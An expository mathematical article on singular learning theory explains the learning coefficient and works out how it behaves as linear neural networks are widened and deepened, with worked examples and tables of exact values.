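# Learning coefficient bounds as neural network width and depth grow

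## What the learning coefficient measures and what a bound on it would mean

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how well a Bayesian learner predicts from a large sample. After n samples, the learner's expected error is about λ/n. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models in which many different parameters give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are the standard example. Sumio Watanabe introduced the coefficient in 2001, and algebraic geometers know it as the real log canonical threshold. λ is half the number of parameters in a classical model but can be much smaller in a neural network, where it depends on both the architecture and the function that generated the data.

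Adding hidden units or layers to a network adds parameters. The question behind learning coefficient bounds is whether λ keeps rising with the number of parameters or stops at some ceiling.

### The model and the volume rule

A network with m inputs and n_out outputs computes a function f(x, w), where w is the vector of its d weights. Bayesian theory requires a probability model, so we add Gaussian noise of unit variance to the outputs. We assume that the data come from a true function f₀ with the same noise, and that some setting of the weights reproduces f₀ exactly (a condition called realizability). The prior density φ(w) is positive on a bounded region of parameter space.

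The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, then reduces to half the mean squared difference between the two functions:

K(w) = ½ E‖f(x, w) − f₀(x)‖²

The average runs over the inputs. The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the optimal set. In a regular model, the classical case, this set is a single point and K rises quadratically in every direction away from it. A neural network usually has a much larger optimal set. For instance, if a hidden unit has zero output weights, its input weights can take any value without changing the function, so lines and planes of parameters are equally good. These lines and planes often cross.

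The learning coefficient describes how much of the prior sits close to this set. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(θ−1)

for some constant c > 0, a positive rational number λ and a positive integer θ, the multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate the rule with two error functions of two parameters. For w₁² + w₂² the low-error region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴ the area shrinks only like ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4: far more parameters are nearly right at any small tolerance. They also read λ as a count of bits. Once the error is small, halving it again takes about λ further bits of information about the parameter.

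Equivalently, the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, continued analytically to the whole complex plane, has its largest pole at −λ, and θ is the order of that pole. The shape of the prior can change c but not λ or θ, as long as the prior density stays between two positive constants.

### Free energy and generalization error

Bayesian statisticians compare models by marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to the observed data after averaging over its prior. The free energy is minus the logarithm of that number. Part of it is unavoidable: even someone who knew the true distribution would pay S per sample, where S is the entropy of the noise. The rest is roughly −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. The exponential is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and negligible where K(w) is well above it, so the integral is about V(1/n), and the volume rule makes that about n^(−λ)(log n)^(θ−1).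 Taking minus the logarithm gives the expected free energy

F(n) = nS + λ log n − (θ − 1) log log n + O(1).

A proper proof has to control the random fluctuation of the training loss around its average. Watanabe did this with resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry.

The generalization error G(n) is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the learner's prediction, where the learner predicts by averaging over its posterior. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, writes it as G(n) = F(n+1) − F(n) − S, the cost of one more sample beyond the noise. Now λ log(n+1) − λ log n is about λ/n, while the log log term changes by something of order 1/(n log n). Hence

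G(n) = λ/n + o(1/n).

The formula is a theorem, but the subtraction is only a heuristic because it ignores the O(1) remainder. θ no longer appears in the leading term, and it affects model comparison slightly and generalization hardly at all.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and θ = 1, so the free energy formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, with penalty (d/2) log n. In general, λ ≤ d/2. If λ ≤ B for some constant B that doesn't depend on width, then the leading term of the Bayesian error is at most B/n however many hidden units the network has. But the formulas describe a fixed network as n goes to infinity, and they don't determine how large n must be before they are accurate for a very wide network.

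### A two-parameter example

The smallest network that shows all this has one input, one hidden unit without an activation function, and one output, so it computes f(x) = abx. If the true function is zero and a and b each range from −1 to 1, then K = ½E[x²]·a²b². The constant factor only rescales ε, so we only need to find the area where a²b² ≤ ε.

Put δ = √ε, so that the condition becomes |ab| ≤ δ, and look at the quarter of the square where both numbers are positive. When a is below δ, every b up to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of δ. When a lies between δ and 1, b may go up to δ/a, and integrating δ/a from δ to 1 contributes δ log(1/δ). Four quarters together give

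V(ε) = 4δ(1 + log 1/δ) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

The power of ε is 1/2, with one logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2 and θ = 2. This λ is less than half the parameter count, d/2 = 1. Over the positive quarter, the zeta function equals 1/(2z+1)² up to that constant factor, and its double pole at z = −1/2 gives the same λ and θ. The general formula for linear networks in Aoyagi (2025), *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, also gives these values when every layer has width one and the true map is zero.

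At ε = 10⁻⁶, about 0.8 per cent of the square satisfies a²b² ≤ ε. A regular two-parameter model would give the disc a² + b² ≤ ε, which is about ten thousand times smaller. With n = 10,000 samples, the free energy penalty is log n ≈ 9.2 for the regular model and ½ log n − log log n ≈ 2.4 for abx, each up to a constant. The leading term of the generalization error is half as large for abx as for the regular model.

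### Local coefficients and their minimum

The optimal parameters of abx form a cross along the two axes. Near the point a = 1, b = 0, the error behaves like b², so the low-error region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Applied only to that neighbourhood, the volume rule gives an exponent of 1/2 without the logarithm, which comes from the centre of the cross.

The exponent computed this way in a small neighbourhood of one parameter w* is the local learning coefficient λ(w*). Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, define it as the limit of the coefficients of shrinking balls around w*. The learning coefficient of the model is the smallest local value over the optimal set. If finitely many small balls cover the optimal set, the total low-error volume is the sum of the low-error volumes in the balls, up to a constant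 factor for overlaps. For small ε, the term with the smallest exponent dominates this sum. At ε = 10⁻⁸, for instance, ε^(1/4) is a hundred times ε^(1/2).

Every local coefficient of abx is 1/2, so taking the minimum is not very instructive there. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives a similar but more useful example. The hidden unit has a squaring activation, so the network computes b(ax)², and the true function is still zero. Up to a constant, K = a⁴b². The optimal set is the same cross, but its two arms now have different local coefficients. Where b = 0 and a is not zero, the coefficient is 1/2. Where a = 0 and b is not zero, the error rises only like a⁴, so the coefficient is 1/4. The model therefore has λ = 1/4, and the posterior concentrates around the arm a = 0 as data accumulate. With the same architecture, λ is 1/2 if the true function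 is instead a nonzero multiple of x² that the network can compute in the interior of its parameter region.

If a network trained in an experiment computes the true function, its exact local coefficient is at least λ. It equals λ only if training ended at one of the parameters where the local coefficient is smallest among those that compute the true function.

### Why upper bounds are the easier half

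Because λ is a minimum, one region of the optimal set is enough to bound it from above. Discarding the rest of parameter space can only reduce the marginal likelihood, so the restricted model's free energy is at least that of the full model, and its coefficient is at least λ. Watanabe's bound for tanh networks starts this way, by keeping only parameters with small input weights. A lower bound needs an argument that covers every optimal parameter. Graziani gives an example where known parameters establish an upper bound, but whether λ equals that bound is unknown because nobody has determined all the real parameters that compute the function.

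The inequality λ ≤ d/2 is the simplest application. At any optimal parameter w* in the interior of the region, K reaches its minimum value of zero, so its first derivatives vanish and K(w) ≤ C‖w − w*‖² nearby. The low-error region therefore contains a ball of radius √(ε/C) around w*, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2).

A ball misses most of the optimal set, so a region that follows the set can give a tighter bound. Suppose that near w* the optimal set is smooth, a curve or surface without crossings or corners, and that its codimension is k, meaning that optimality imposes k independent conditions. We can then choose coordinates (u, v) in which the optimal set is u = 0, with k coordinates in u and d − k in v. The same Taylor argument gives K ≤ C‖u‖², with no restriction on v, so a tube of radius √(ε/C) around the optimal set fits inside the low-error region. The tube's volume is proportional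 to ε^(k/2), so λ ≤ k/2. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, takes this bound from Watanabe's 2009 textbook and points out that most points of an optimal set are smooth, so the bound nearly always applies.

The upper bound of half the codimension need not be sharp. On the arm a = 0 of the squaring network, the bound is 1/2 and the true value is 1/4. Kurumadani works out a less artificial case, a three-parameter mixture of two binomial distributions with data from a single binomial. The optimal set near the chosen point is a line, so the codimension is 2 and the bound is 1. The local learning coefficient is 3/4, because K grows quadratically in one direction across the line and only as the fourth power of distance in the other.

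Muta and Imaizumi give a lower bound: λ(w*) is at least half the rank of the Hessian of K (its matrix of second derivatives) at w*. At a smooth point, λ(w*) therefore lies between half the Hessian rank and half the codimension, and equals both when they agree. In the binomial mixture, these bounds are 1/2 and 1, and the local coefficient is 3/4. The lower bound usefully constrains λ itself only if the Hessian has high enough rank at every optimal parameter, which is often not the case for networks. For abx, the Hessian is zero at the centre of the cross.

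Even an upper bound below d/2 can grow without limit as the network widens. For example, a network with m inputs, one hidden layer of H units, n_out outputs and no biases has d = H(m + n_out) parameters. If the activation is zero at zero and the true function is the zero function, K vanishes whenever all Hn_out output weights are zero, and also whenever all Hm input weights are zero, so λ ≤ ½H·min(m, n_out). With 10 inputs, one output and 100 hidden units, this bound is 50, compared with d/2 = 550, but it still doubles when the width doubles.

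### What could bound λ when a network grows

No general formula expresses λ in terms of network size. Watanabe, discussing one-hidden-layer tanh networks in July 2026, still called it "unknown how λ depends on the size of the learning machine". Several different quantities could bound λ from above, so a claim that λ "stays bounded" means little unless we know which quantity bounds it.

The learner's own parameter count always supplies the bound d/2. This is no help for a growing network, since d grows with it.

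A more interesting candidate is the size of the smallest network that computes the true function. Say that network has H* hidden units, and call the learner's other H − H* units redundant. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) separates the weights this way for one-hidden-layer networks with smooth, non-polynomial activations. The true units have (m + n_out)H* weights and contribute half that number to the bound. The bound depends on the width H only through the redundant units, which have (m + n_out)(H − H*) weights. Each redundant unit could add as much as (m + n_out)/2, as in a regular model, or much less.

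The example abx rules out the strongest version of this idea, that λ never exceeds half the parameter count of the smallest sufficient network. The zero function needs no hidden units and no parameters, so this bound would be zero, but λ = 1/2. For λ to be zero, V(ε) must stay above a positive constant as ε shrinks, which requires the set of optimal parameters to have positive prior volume. When K is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), that happens only if the network computes the true function at every parameter value. This restriction doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because the kink in ReLU can make K non-analytic.

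The remaining candidate is a ceiling set by the input and output dimensions alone. Linear networks, the first family for which mathematicians found exact values, have a ceiling of half the product m·n_out. In the abx example this is 1/2, which is exactly λ. Such a ceiling would hold for every true function, simple or complicated, so it would not by itself show that a large network has a low learning coefficient when the true function is simple. The ceiling can also be high. For a 32-by-32 colour image with 3,072 input values and 10 output classes, it is 15,360.

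The effects of width and depth on λ are separate questions, and both require holding the true function fixed. If the true function also became more complicated as the network grew, a rise in λ could reflect the harder task rather than redundant parameters. A wider network can compute the same function as before by giving its new units zero output weights. A deeper network can do so if the added layer passes its input on unchanged. A sufficiently wide linear layer can do this, as can a sufficiently wide ReLU layer placed after another ReLU layer, but a tanh layer cannot do it exactly. Comparing tanh networks of different depths therefore requires a true function that both can compute, and the zero function is the obvious choice.

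Width and depth also increase the parameter count differently. In a one-hidden-layer network, each new unit adds m + n_out weights, while a new layer between two hidden layers of width H adds H². A new unit adds a term to the function, whereas a new layer composes the function with another map, and their effects on the optimal set can be quite different. Inserting one more linear layer into the two-parameter example, so that it computes abcx, raises half the parameter count from 1 to 3/2 and the multiplicity from 2 to 3, but leaves λ at 1/2.

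## Exact values when a linear network is widened

A network with one hidden layer and no activation function computes f(x) = ABx, where B is an H × m matrix of input weights and A is an n_out × H matrix of output weights. The example abx is the case m = H = n_out = 1. Statisticians call this model reduced rank regression. When H is smaller than both m and n_out, it is multivariate linear regression with a coefficient matrix of rank at most H. Once H reaches the smaller of m and n_out, the network can compute every linear map, and further units add parameters but no new functions. We take the true function to be a linear map x ↦ Tx and write r for the rank of T, which is the number of hidden units in the smallest network that computes it.

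Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found λ and θ for every combination of m, H, n_out and r in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (2005). Earlier papers had given only upper bounds. The solution requires H ≥ r, because a narrower network cannot compute T. The simulations in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) used six inputs, six outputs and a true map of rank 3, so theoretical values exist only for widths of 3 and above.

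*Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2010) restates the theorem as four cases with separate formulas. Exact calculations of this kind use blow-ups, repeated changes of coordinates that turn the error function into a product of powers. We can get the same numbers with much less algebra by counting how many independent conditions a parameter must satisfy to be optimal. Counting alone proves only an upper bound, so proving that the values are exact requires a separate argument.

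### Separating the true map from the redundant units

Suppose no nontrivial linear combination of the inputs is always zero, or equivalently, the matrix E[xxᵀ] is positive definite. Then K(w) lies between two positive constant multiples of ‖AB − T‖², the sum of the squared entries of AB − T. Constant factors don't affect λ, so we can compute it from ‖AB − T‖² without considering the inputs.

We can also change basis in the input and output spaces so that T has r ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This distorts distances only by bounded factors, so it again leaves λ unchanged. λ therefore depends on T only through its rank, regardless of the size of its entries. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) uses this fact when tabulating the coefficients for model selection.

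For AB to equal T, the first r rows and first r columns of AB must match those of T. This imposes rm + r·n_out − r² = r(m + n_out − r) conditions, where we subtract r² to avoid counting the r × r corner shared by the rows and columns twice. This is also the dimension of the set of n_out × m matrices of rank r, which is the number of free coefficients needed to specify the true map once its rank is known.

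The rest of the problem is a smaller network with m′ = m − r inputs, H′ = H − r hidden units and n′ = n_out − r outputs, whose true function is zero. To see this, let A₁ be the first r rows of A and B₁ the first r columns of B. Near an optimal parameter, A₁B₁ is close to the identity, so the H-dimensional hidden space splits into the r-dimensional column space of B₁, which carries the true map, and the (H − r)-dimensional space of vectors that A₁ sends to zero. When the first r rows and columns of AB match those of the true map, the remaining block is a product of two matrices that acts only through this (H − r)-dimensional space, and it must be zero.

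The conditions on the first r rows and columns involve different coordinates from the conditions on the smaller network. The error is therefore equivalent to a sum of two functions of separate variables, whose learning coefficients add. The true map contributes r(m + n_out − r)/2. If H = r, there are no redundant units and λ equals this value.

### Counting the conditions on the redundant units

It remains to count the conditions for AB = 0, where B is now H′ × m′ and A is n′ × H′. The answer depends on the rank k of B. An H′ × m′ matrix of rank k is determined by k independent rows and k independent columns, which fix the other (H′ − k)(m′ − k) entries. Having rank k therefore imposes (H′ − k)(m′ − k) conditions on B. Each of the n′ rows of A must then be orthogonal to the k-dimensional column space of B, which takes k conditions per row. The total is

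c(k) = (H′ − k)(m′ − k) + n′k.

The codimension of the whole solution set is the smallest value of c(k) for k between 0 and min(H′, m′), since the piece with the fewest conditions has the largest dimension.

*Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) gives a small example with two inputs, two outputs and a true function of zero. At H = 2, the solutions of AB = 0 form three pieces. In two of them, A or B is zero, which takes four conditions. In the third, both matrices have rank at most one and their product is zero, which takes only three. The codimension is therefore 3, which gives a bound of 3/2 on λ, compared with half the parameter count, which is 4. At H = 3 there are two pieces, one where A has rank at most one and one where B does, and both have codimension 4. At H = 4 there is a single piece, also of codimension 4. The codimension stops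 growing at H = 3, while the number of parameters rises from 8 at H = 2 to 16 at H = 4.

In general, we can find the minimum by expanding c(k) as k² − (H′ + m′ − n′)k + H′m′. This is a parabola in k with its lowest point at k = (H′ + m′ − n′)/2, and there are two cases.

If one of the three numbers m′, H′ and n′ is at least as large as the sum of the other two, the lowest point lies at or beyond the end of the allowed range, so the minimum is the product of the two smaller numbers. For example, if H′ ≥ m′ + n′, the best choice is k = m′ and the minimum is m′n′. These conditions cover three of the four cases in the theorem.

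In the remaining case, the lowest point lies inside the range. Adding the conditions for the true map and halving gives

λ = m·n_out/2 − (m + n_out − r − H)²/8,

plus 1/8 if m + n_out + H + r is odd. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, write the formula in this form, which makes the approach to m·n_out/2 easy to see. The extra 1/8 appears because k must be a whole number. When the sum is odd, the lowest point of the parabola falls halfway between two whole numbers, and the two neighbouring ranks tie. In these cases θ = 2, while in all others θ = 1.

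### Why half the codimension is exact here

The tube argument proves that λ is at most half the codimension. For linear networks of any depth, λ is exactly half the codimension. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed this by computing the codimension of the set of matrices with a given product, for any number of matrices, and comparing it with Aoyagi's exact formula for λ. They call these networks "mildly singular" for this reason.

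For a general error function, λ can fall below half the codimension in two ways. The error can be unusually flat around most of the optimal set, as with the squaring network, or the optimal set can have a sharp point or a crossing with an unusually large low-error region around it. For example, the optimal set of K = (y² − x³)² is a curve with a sharp point at the origin. The codimension is 1, so the upper bound is 1/2. But with δ = √ε, the low-error region contains a rectangle around the origin with sides proportional to δ^(1/3) and δ^(1/2). Its area is proportional to δ^(5/6) = ε^(5/12), so λ is at most 5/12.

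We can rule out the unusual flatness directly for linear networks. If A and B change by small amounts dA and dB, their product changes by (dA)B + A(dB) to first order. Suppose that B has rank k and A has rank H′ − k, the largest rank it can have when AB = 0. In suitable bases, these changes can reach every entry of the product except a block of size (n′ − H′ + k) × (m′ − k). The number of entries they reach is

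n′m′ − (n′ − H′ + k)(m′ − k) = (H′ − k)(m′ − k) + n′k,

which is exactly the number of conditions c(k). The error therefore grows quadratically in every direction across the optimal set. This argument covers the best k whenever H′ ≤ m′ + n′. For wider networks it is simpler still, because B then has full rank and (dA)B alone can reach every entry. At a typical point in the largest piece, the Hessian rank equals the codimension, and the lower and upper bounds on the local coefficient coincide. Kurumadani recomputed λ at smooth points for particular combinations of m, H, n_out and r and got the same values as Aoyagi and Watanabe.

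Crossings are harder to rule out. At A = B = 0, the error rises only as the fourth power of the distance, so a ball with radius proportional to ε^(1/4) fits inside the low-error region. The smaller network's coefficient is therefore at most a quarter of its parameter count. If that network has 8 inputs, 3 hidden units and 8 outputs, it has 48 weights and this bound is 12. The minimum of c(k) is 22, so half the codimension is 11, which is already smaller. The flatness at A = B = 0 doesn't improve the bound here because the ball is narrow in all 48 directions. We need the exact calculation to exclude a lower value from a region of some other shape.

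Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expected the equality to also hold locally at each optimal parameter, but had not proved this as of 2024. The global equality makes linear networks unusual, since the learning coefficient of a tanh network need not equal half the codimension.

### Ten inputs, ten outputs and a true map of rank 2

Let m = n_out = 10 and r = 2. The true map imposes 2 × 18 = 36 conditions at every width. The smaller network has m′ = n′ = 8, so c(k) = (H′ − k)(8 − k) + 8k. In the table, λ is half the sum of 36 and the minimum of c(k).

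| Width H | Redundant units H′ | Best rank k | Total conditions | λ | θ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 36 + 0 = 36 | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 36 + 8 = 44 | 22 | 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 36 + 22 = 58 | 29 | 2 | 50 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 36 + 48 = 84 | 42 | 1 | 100 |
| 15 | 13 | 6 or 7 | 36 + 62 = 98 | 49 | 2 | 150 |
| 17 | 15 | 7 or 8 | 36 + 64 = 100 | 50 | 2 | 170 |
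| 18 | 16 | 8 | 36 + 64 = 100 | 50 | 1 | 180 |
| 100 | 98 | 8 | 36 + 64 = 100 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 |

Even the smallest sufficient network has λ = 18 rather than 20. Its 40 parameters include four redundant ones, because we can multiply B by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix and A by the inverse without changing the product.

The first redundant unit adds 4 to λ, compared with 10 for a unit in a regular model. This raises λ to 22, which is more than half the parameter count of the smallest sufficient network, so half that count fails as a bound for nonzero true functions too. Later units add less. Going from H = 15 to 16 and from 16 to 17 adds 0.5 each time, and after that λ doesn't change.

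*Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) plots the same comparison for five inputs, five outputs and a true map of rank 2. The formula gives λ = 8 at H = 2 and λ = 12.5 for all H ≥ 7, while half the parameter count grows by 5 with each added hidden unit.

The best rank k describes how the redundant units are divided between the two matrices at the parameters that dominate the posterior. At H = 10 the best k is 4, so B has rank 4 on the eight redundant units, and A has rank 4 on the directions that B does not use. Including the true map, both matrices have rank 6, although each could have rank 10.

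At H = 10, the local coefficient is 42 at some optimal parameters and higher at others. If B is invertible, then A must equal TB⁻¹, and small changes in A alone can move the product in all 100 directions, so the local coefficient is 50. A network that has learned T exactly can therefore have a local coefficient anywhere from 42 to 50, depending on the solution it reached. Muta and Imaizumi study this variation when H is smaller than both m and n_out, and derive different generalization bounds for different optimal parameters of the same model.

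### The ceiling at half of m·n_out

λ stops growing by the time H reaches m + n_out − r. If r is smaller than both m and n_out, it actually arrives at its final value one unit earlier, and the last unit only lowers θ from 2 to 1. The network abx is at this earlier width: a second hidden unit would leave λ at 1/2 and lower θ to 1.

The learning coefficient λ is at most m·n_out/2. Ordinary linear regression from m inputs to n_out outputs has this λ, because it is a regular model with m·n_out coefficients. A wide network can't exceed this value because its optimal set includes a part where B has full rank m′ on the redundant units. This part imposes no conditions on B, since a typical matrix has full rank, and m′n′ conditions on A. Adding the conditions for the true map gives a total of r(m + n_out − r) + (m − r)(n_out − r) = m·n_out. This part exists in any network with H′ ≥ m′, and its codimension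 doesn't depend on H. In narrower networks, the full-rank part imposes fewer conditions.

The network can already compute every 10 × 10 linear map at H = 10, but λ still rises from 42 to 50 between H = 10 and H = 17 because widening changes the prior over maps. A smooth prior on A and B induces a prior on the product AB, which at H = 10 is strongly concentrated near maps of low rank. By the volume rule, the prior probability of a map within distance δ of T is proportional to δ⁸⁴, since δ² plays the role of ε and λ = 42. A ball of radius δ in the 100-dimensional space of maps has volume proportional to δ¹⁰⁰, so the average prior density in the ball grows like δ⁻¹⁶ as the ball shrinks. This concentration weakens as the network widens. At H = 17 the density near T grows only logarithmically, and from H = 18 onwards it stays bounded. To leading order, the learner then does no better than one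 who puts an ordinary smooth prior on the 100 regression coefficients.

Widening a linear network therefore raises λ from r(m + n_out − r)/2, which depends on the rank r of the true map, to m·n_out/2, which depends only on the input and output dimensions. With 1,000 hidden units and 20,000 parameters, a Bayesian learner has a leading error of 50/n, the same as ordinary regression, rather than the 10,000/n of a regular model with 20,000 parameters. But the wide network loses the advantage of a simple true map, which gave a leading error of 18/n at H = 2.

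At intermediate widths, λ still depends on the rank of T. With ten inputs, ten outputs and H = 10, λ is 37.5 when T has rank 0, 42 for rank 2, 47 for rank 5 and 50 for rank 10. At H = 20, λ is 50 for all four ranks. When T has the largest possible rank, λ equals the ceiling at every width for which the network can compute T. Liu and Suzuki tested such a case with three inputs, four outputs, three hidden units and T of rank 3. The exact value of λ is 6, and half the parameter count is 10.5. Their estimate from posterior averages at two temperatures was 6.329.

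Aoyagi showed in 2025 that giving every unit a bias adds exactly n_out/2 to λ, whatever the width. The hidden biases add nothing to λ because they only shift the output by a constant vector, which the output biases can already do. The ceiling therefore rises from m·n_out/2 to (m + 1)n_out/2, the value for linear regression with an intercept.

The width at which λ reaches its ceiling depends on the larger of the network's input and output dimensions. A linear network sized like a classifier, with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, has λ = 7,692.5 at H = 5 when the true map has rank 5. Each hidden unit beyond these five adds only 2.5 over almost the whole range of widths below the ceiling. λ is therefore 7,930 at H = 100, where half the parameter count is 154,100, and 10,180 at H = 1,000. It reaches its ceiling of 15,360 only when H is about 3,076, although ten hidden units are enough to compute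 every linear map between these dimensions.

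## Exact values when a linear network is deepened

A linear network with L weight matrices computes f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. Ordinary linear regression is the case L = 1, and a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. If every hidden layer has at least as many units as the smaller of m and n_out, a network of any depth can compute every linear map from inputs to outputs. Adding more matrices then adds parameters but no new functions. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, call the input-output behaviour of these networks trivial but their geometry "highly non-trivial".

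In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published exact values of λ and θ for every depth and combination of widths. λ stays bounded as the number of layers goes to infinity, and in some networks it falls. Since λ is half the codimension of the optimal set at every depth, we can again find its value by counting conditions.

### Losing dimensions one at a time

Suppose that all L + 1 layers, including the input and output layers, have width H and that the true function is zero. As the H-dimensional input space passes through the network, each matrix can send some of the remaining directions to zero, and no directions can remain after the last matrix.

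An H × H matrix sends some direction to zero if its determinant is zero, which is one condition. The first loss of a dimension requires only this condition, because the direction can be any of those in the full space. Before the i-th loss, H − i + 1 dimensions remain, and the matrix has to send a direction in this remaining space to zero. Lying in that space imposes i − 1 further conditions on the direction, so the i-th loss requires i conditions in total. If every loss happens in a different matrix, the H losses require 1 + 2 + … + H = H(H + 1)/2 conditions.

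A network with fewer than H matrices has to lose several dimensions in the same matrix, which takes more conditions. For example, reducing the first matrix to rank H − 2 takes four conditions, while losing the same two dimensions in separate matrices takes only 1 + 2 = 3. In general, every pair of losses that share a matrix adds one condition. With a single matrix, all H(H − 1)/2 pairs share it, and the total is H² because all H² entries must be zero.

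The arrangement with the lowest count spreads the losses as evenly as possible over the matrices. Once L reaches H, no two losses have to share a matrix, so adding more matrices can't reduce the count. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved that this lowest count is the codimension of the optimal set.

If the true map has rank r, it imposes r(2H − r) conditions of its own, as it does in a network with one hidden layer. The losses then concern only the excess width Δ = H − r. Adding the two counts and halving gives

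λ = rH − r²/2 + (L + 1)Δ²/(4L) + a(L − a)/(4L),

where a is the remainder when we divide Δ by L, or L itself if the division is exact. This is the number of matrices that lose one dimension more than the others, or all of them if the losses are equal. When L ≥ Δ ≥ 1, a equals Δ, and the last two terms add up to

[(L + 1)Δ² + Δ(L − Δ)]/(4L) = Δ(Δ + 1)/4.

The depth has cancelled. For every L ≥ Δ, λ is exactly rH − r²/2 + Δ(Δ + 1)/4.

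With H = 10 and r = 2, the excess width is 8 and the true map imposes 36 conditions.

| Matrices L | Dimensions lost in each matrix | Total conditions | λ | θ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 + 64 = 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 36 + 48 = 84 | 42 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 36 + 43 = 79 | 39.5 | 3 | 150 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 36 + 40 = 76 | 38 | 1 | 200 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 36 + 38 = 74 | 37 | 9 | 300 |
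| 8 | 1 in each | 36 + 36 = 72 | 36 | 1 | 400 |
| 9 | 1 in eight, 0 in one | 36 + 36 = 72 | 36 | 9 | 450 |
| 100 | 1 in eight, 0 in the rest | 36 + 36 = 72 | 36 | 737 | 5,000 |

Depth lowers λ by at most Δ(Δ − 1)/4, which is 14 here, and adding the second matrix accounts for 8 of that. At L = 8, the parameters that dominate the posterior have eight matrices of rank 9, one short of full rank. Their product has rank 2 because each matrix removes a different direction.

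The benefit of depth comes from the large set of parameters with matrices just short of full rank, rather than from the point where all weights are zero. The error near the zero point does get flatter as the network gets deeper. If the true function is zero, the error there rises only as the 2L-th power of the distance, so a ball with radius proportional to ε^(1/(2L)) fits inside the low-error region. But the network has LH² weights, so the ball's volume is proportional to ε^(LH²/(2L)) = ε^(H²/2). This gives an upper bound of H²/2 at every depth, no better than ordinary regression, because the extra dimensions exactly cancel the effect of the extra flatness.

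*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) studies the same flatness in networks with one unit per layer and derives a threshold of 1/(2L) from the single direction in which all the weights shrink together. This threshold goes to zero as the depth L grows, but the true λ is 1/2 at every depth. Estimating λ from the flatness of the error along one line can therefore be very misleading.

### Multiplicity grows with depth

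λ stops changing at L = Δ, but θ doesn't. For larger L it equals Δ(L − Δ) + 1, so it grows linearly with the number of matrices. In a chain with one unit per layer and a true function of zero, θ is simply L.

We can calculate the effect on the low-error volume exactly for this chain. Let every weight range from −1 to 1 and drop the constant factor in K, as in the example abx. With δ = √ε and u = log(1/δ), the fraction of the parameter cube where |w₁w₂⋯w_L| ≤ δ is

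δ (1 + u + u²/2! + … + u^(L−1)/(L−1)!).

At ε = 10⁻⁶, this fraction is 0.8 per cent for L = 2, 18 per cent for L = 5 and 84 per cent for L = 10, although all three networks have λ = 1/2. A product of ten numbers below one is usually tiny, so most of the prior for L = 10 is close to the zero function. Estimating the exponent from the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at this tolerance would give about 0.44 for L = 2 and 0.06 for L = 10. Both slopes approach 1/2 as ε shrinks, but the deeper network needs a much smaller ε to get close.

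The same delay affects the free energy. For the 100-matrix network in the table, the terms in n beyond the noise are 36 log n − 736 log log n, which is negative for all practical sample sizes and becomes positive only when n is about 10⁴⁰. The expected free energy can't fall below nS, because the difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the O(1) remainder must be large enough to offset this negative value. The floor of 36 is correct in the limit of large n, but for a very deep network it is little guide to any real dataset. At L = 8, the log log n term vanishes because θ = 1, although the formula still doesn't give the size of the remainder.

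### The formula for layers of different widths

When layers have different widths, as they do in most networks, Aoyagi's theorem includes a rule for deciding which layers affect λ. To see why some layers don't, suppose that k dimensions remain and the next layer has w units. To lose one dimension, the matrix between them must have rank k − 1 on the remaining space, which imposes w − k + 1 conditions. Losing a dimension therefore requires more conditions at wider layers. In the arrangement that requires the fewest conditions, sufficiently wide layers lose no dimensions, and their widths do not affect λ.

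The procedure for applying the theorem subtracts r from every width, including m and n_out, and sorts the resulting excess widths so that Δ₀ ≤ Δ₁ ≤ … ≤ Δ_L. It selects the two smallest, sets ℓ = 1, and then tests the rest in order. If ℓ times the next excess width is at most the sum of those already selected, the procedure selects it too and increases ℓ by one. It stops at the first excess width that fails the test, since all later ones would fail as well, and has then selected ℓ + 1 layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give an equivalent form of this rule, which is simpler than Aoyagi's original set of inequalities.

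Let σ be the sum of the selected excess widths, and let a be the remainder when we divide σ by ℓ, again taking a = ℓ if the division is exact. Then

λ = r(m + n_out − r)/2 + [σ² + a(ℓ − a)]/(4ℓ) − (Δ₀² + … + Δ_ℓ²)/4,

θ = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

Aoyagi restated the theorem in this general form in 2025. Biases add n_out/2 to λ at every depth and leave θ unchanged. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi print the multiplicity without the final +1, but the +1 is necessary because the network abx has a double pole and a(ℓ − a) = 1.

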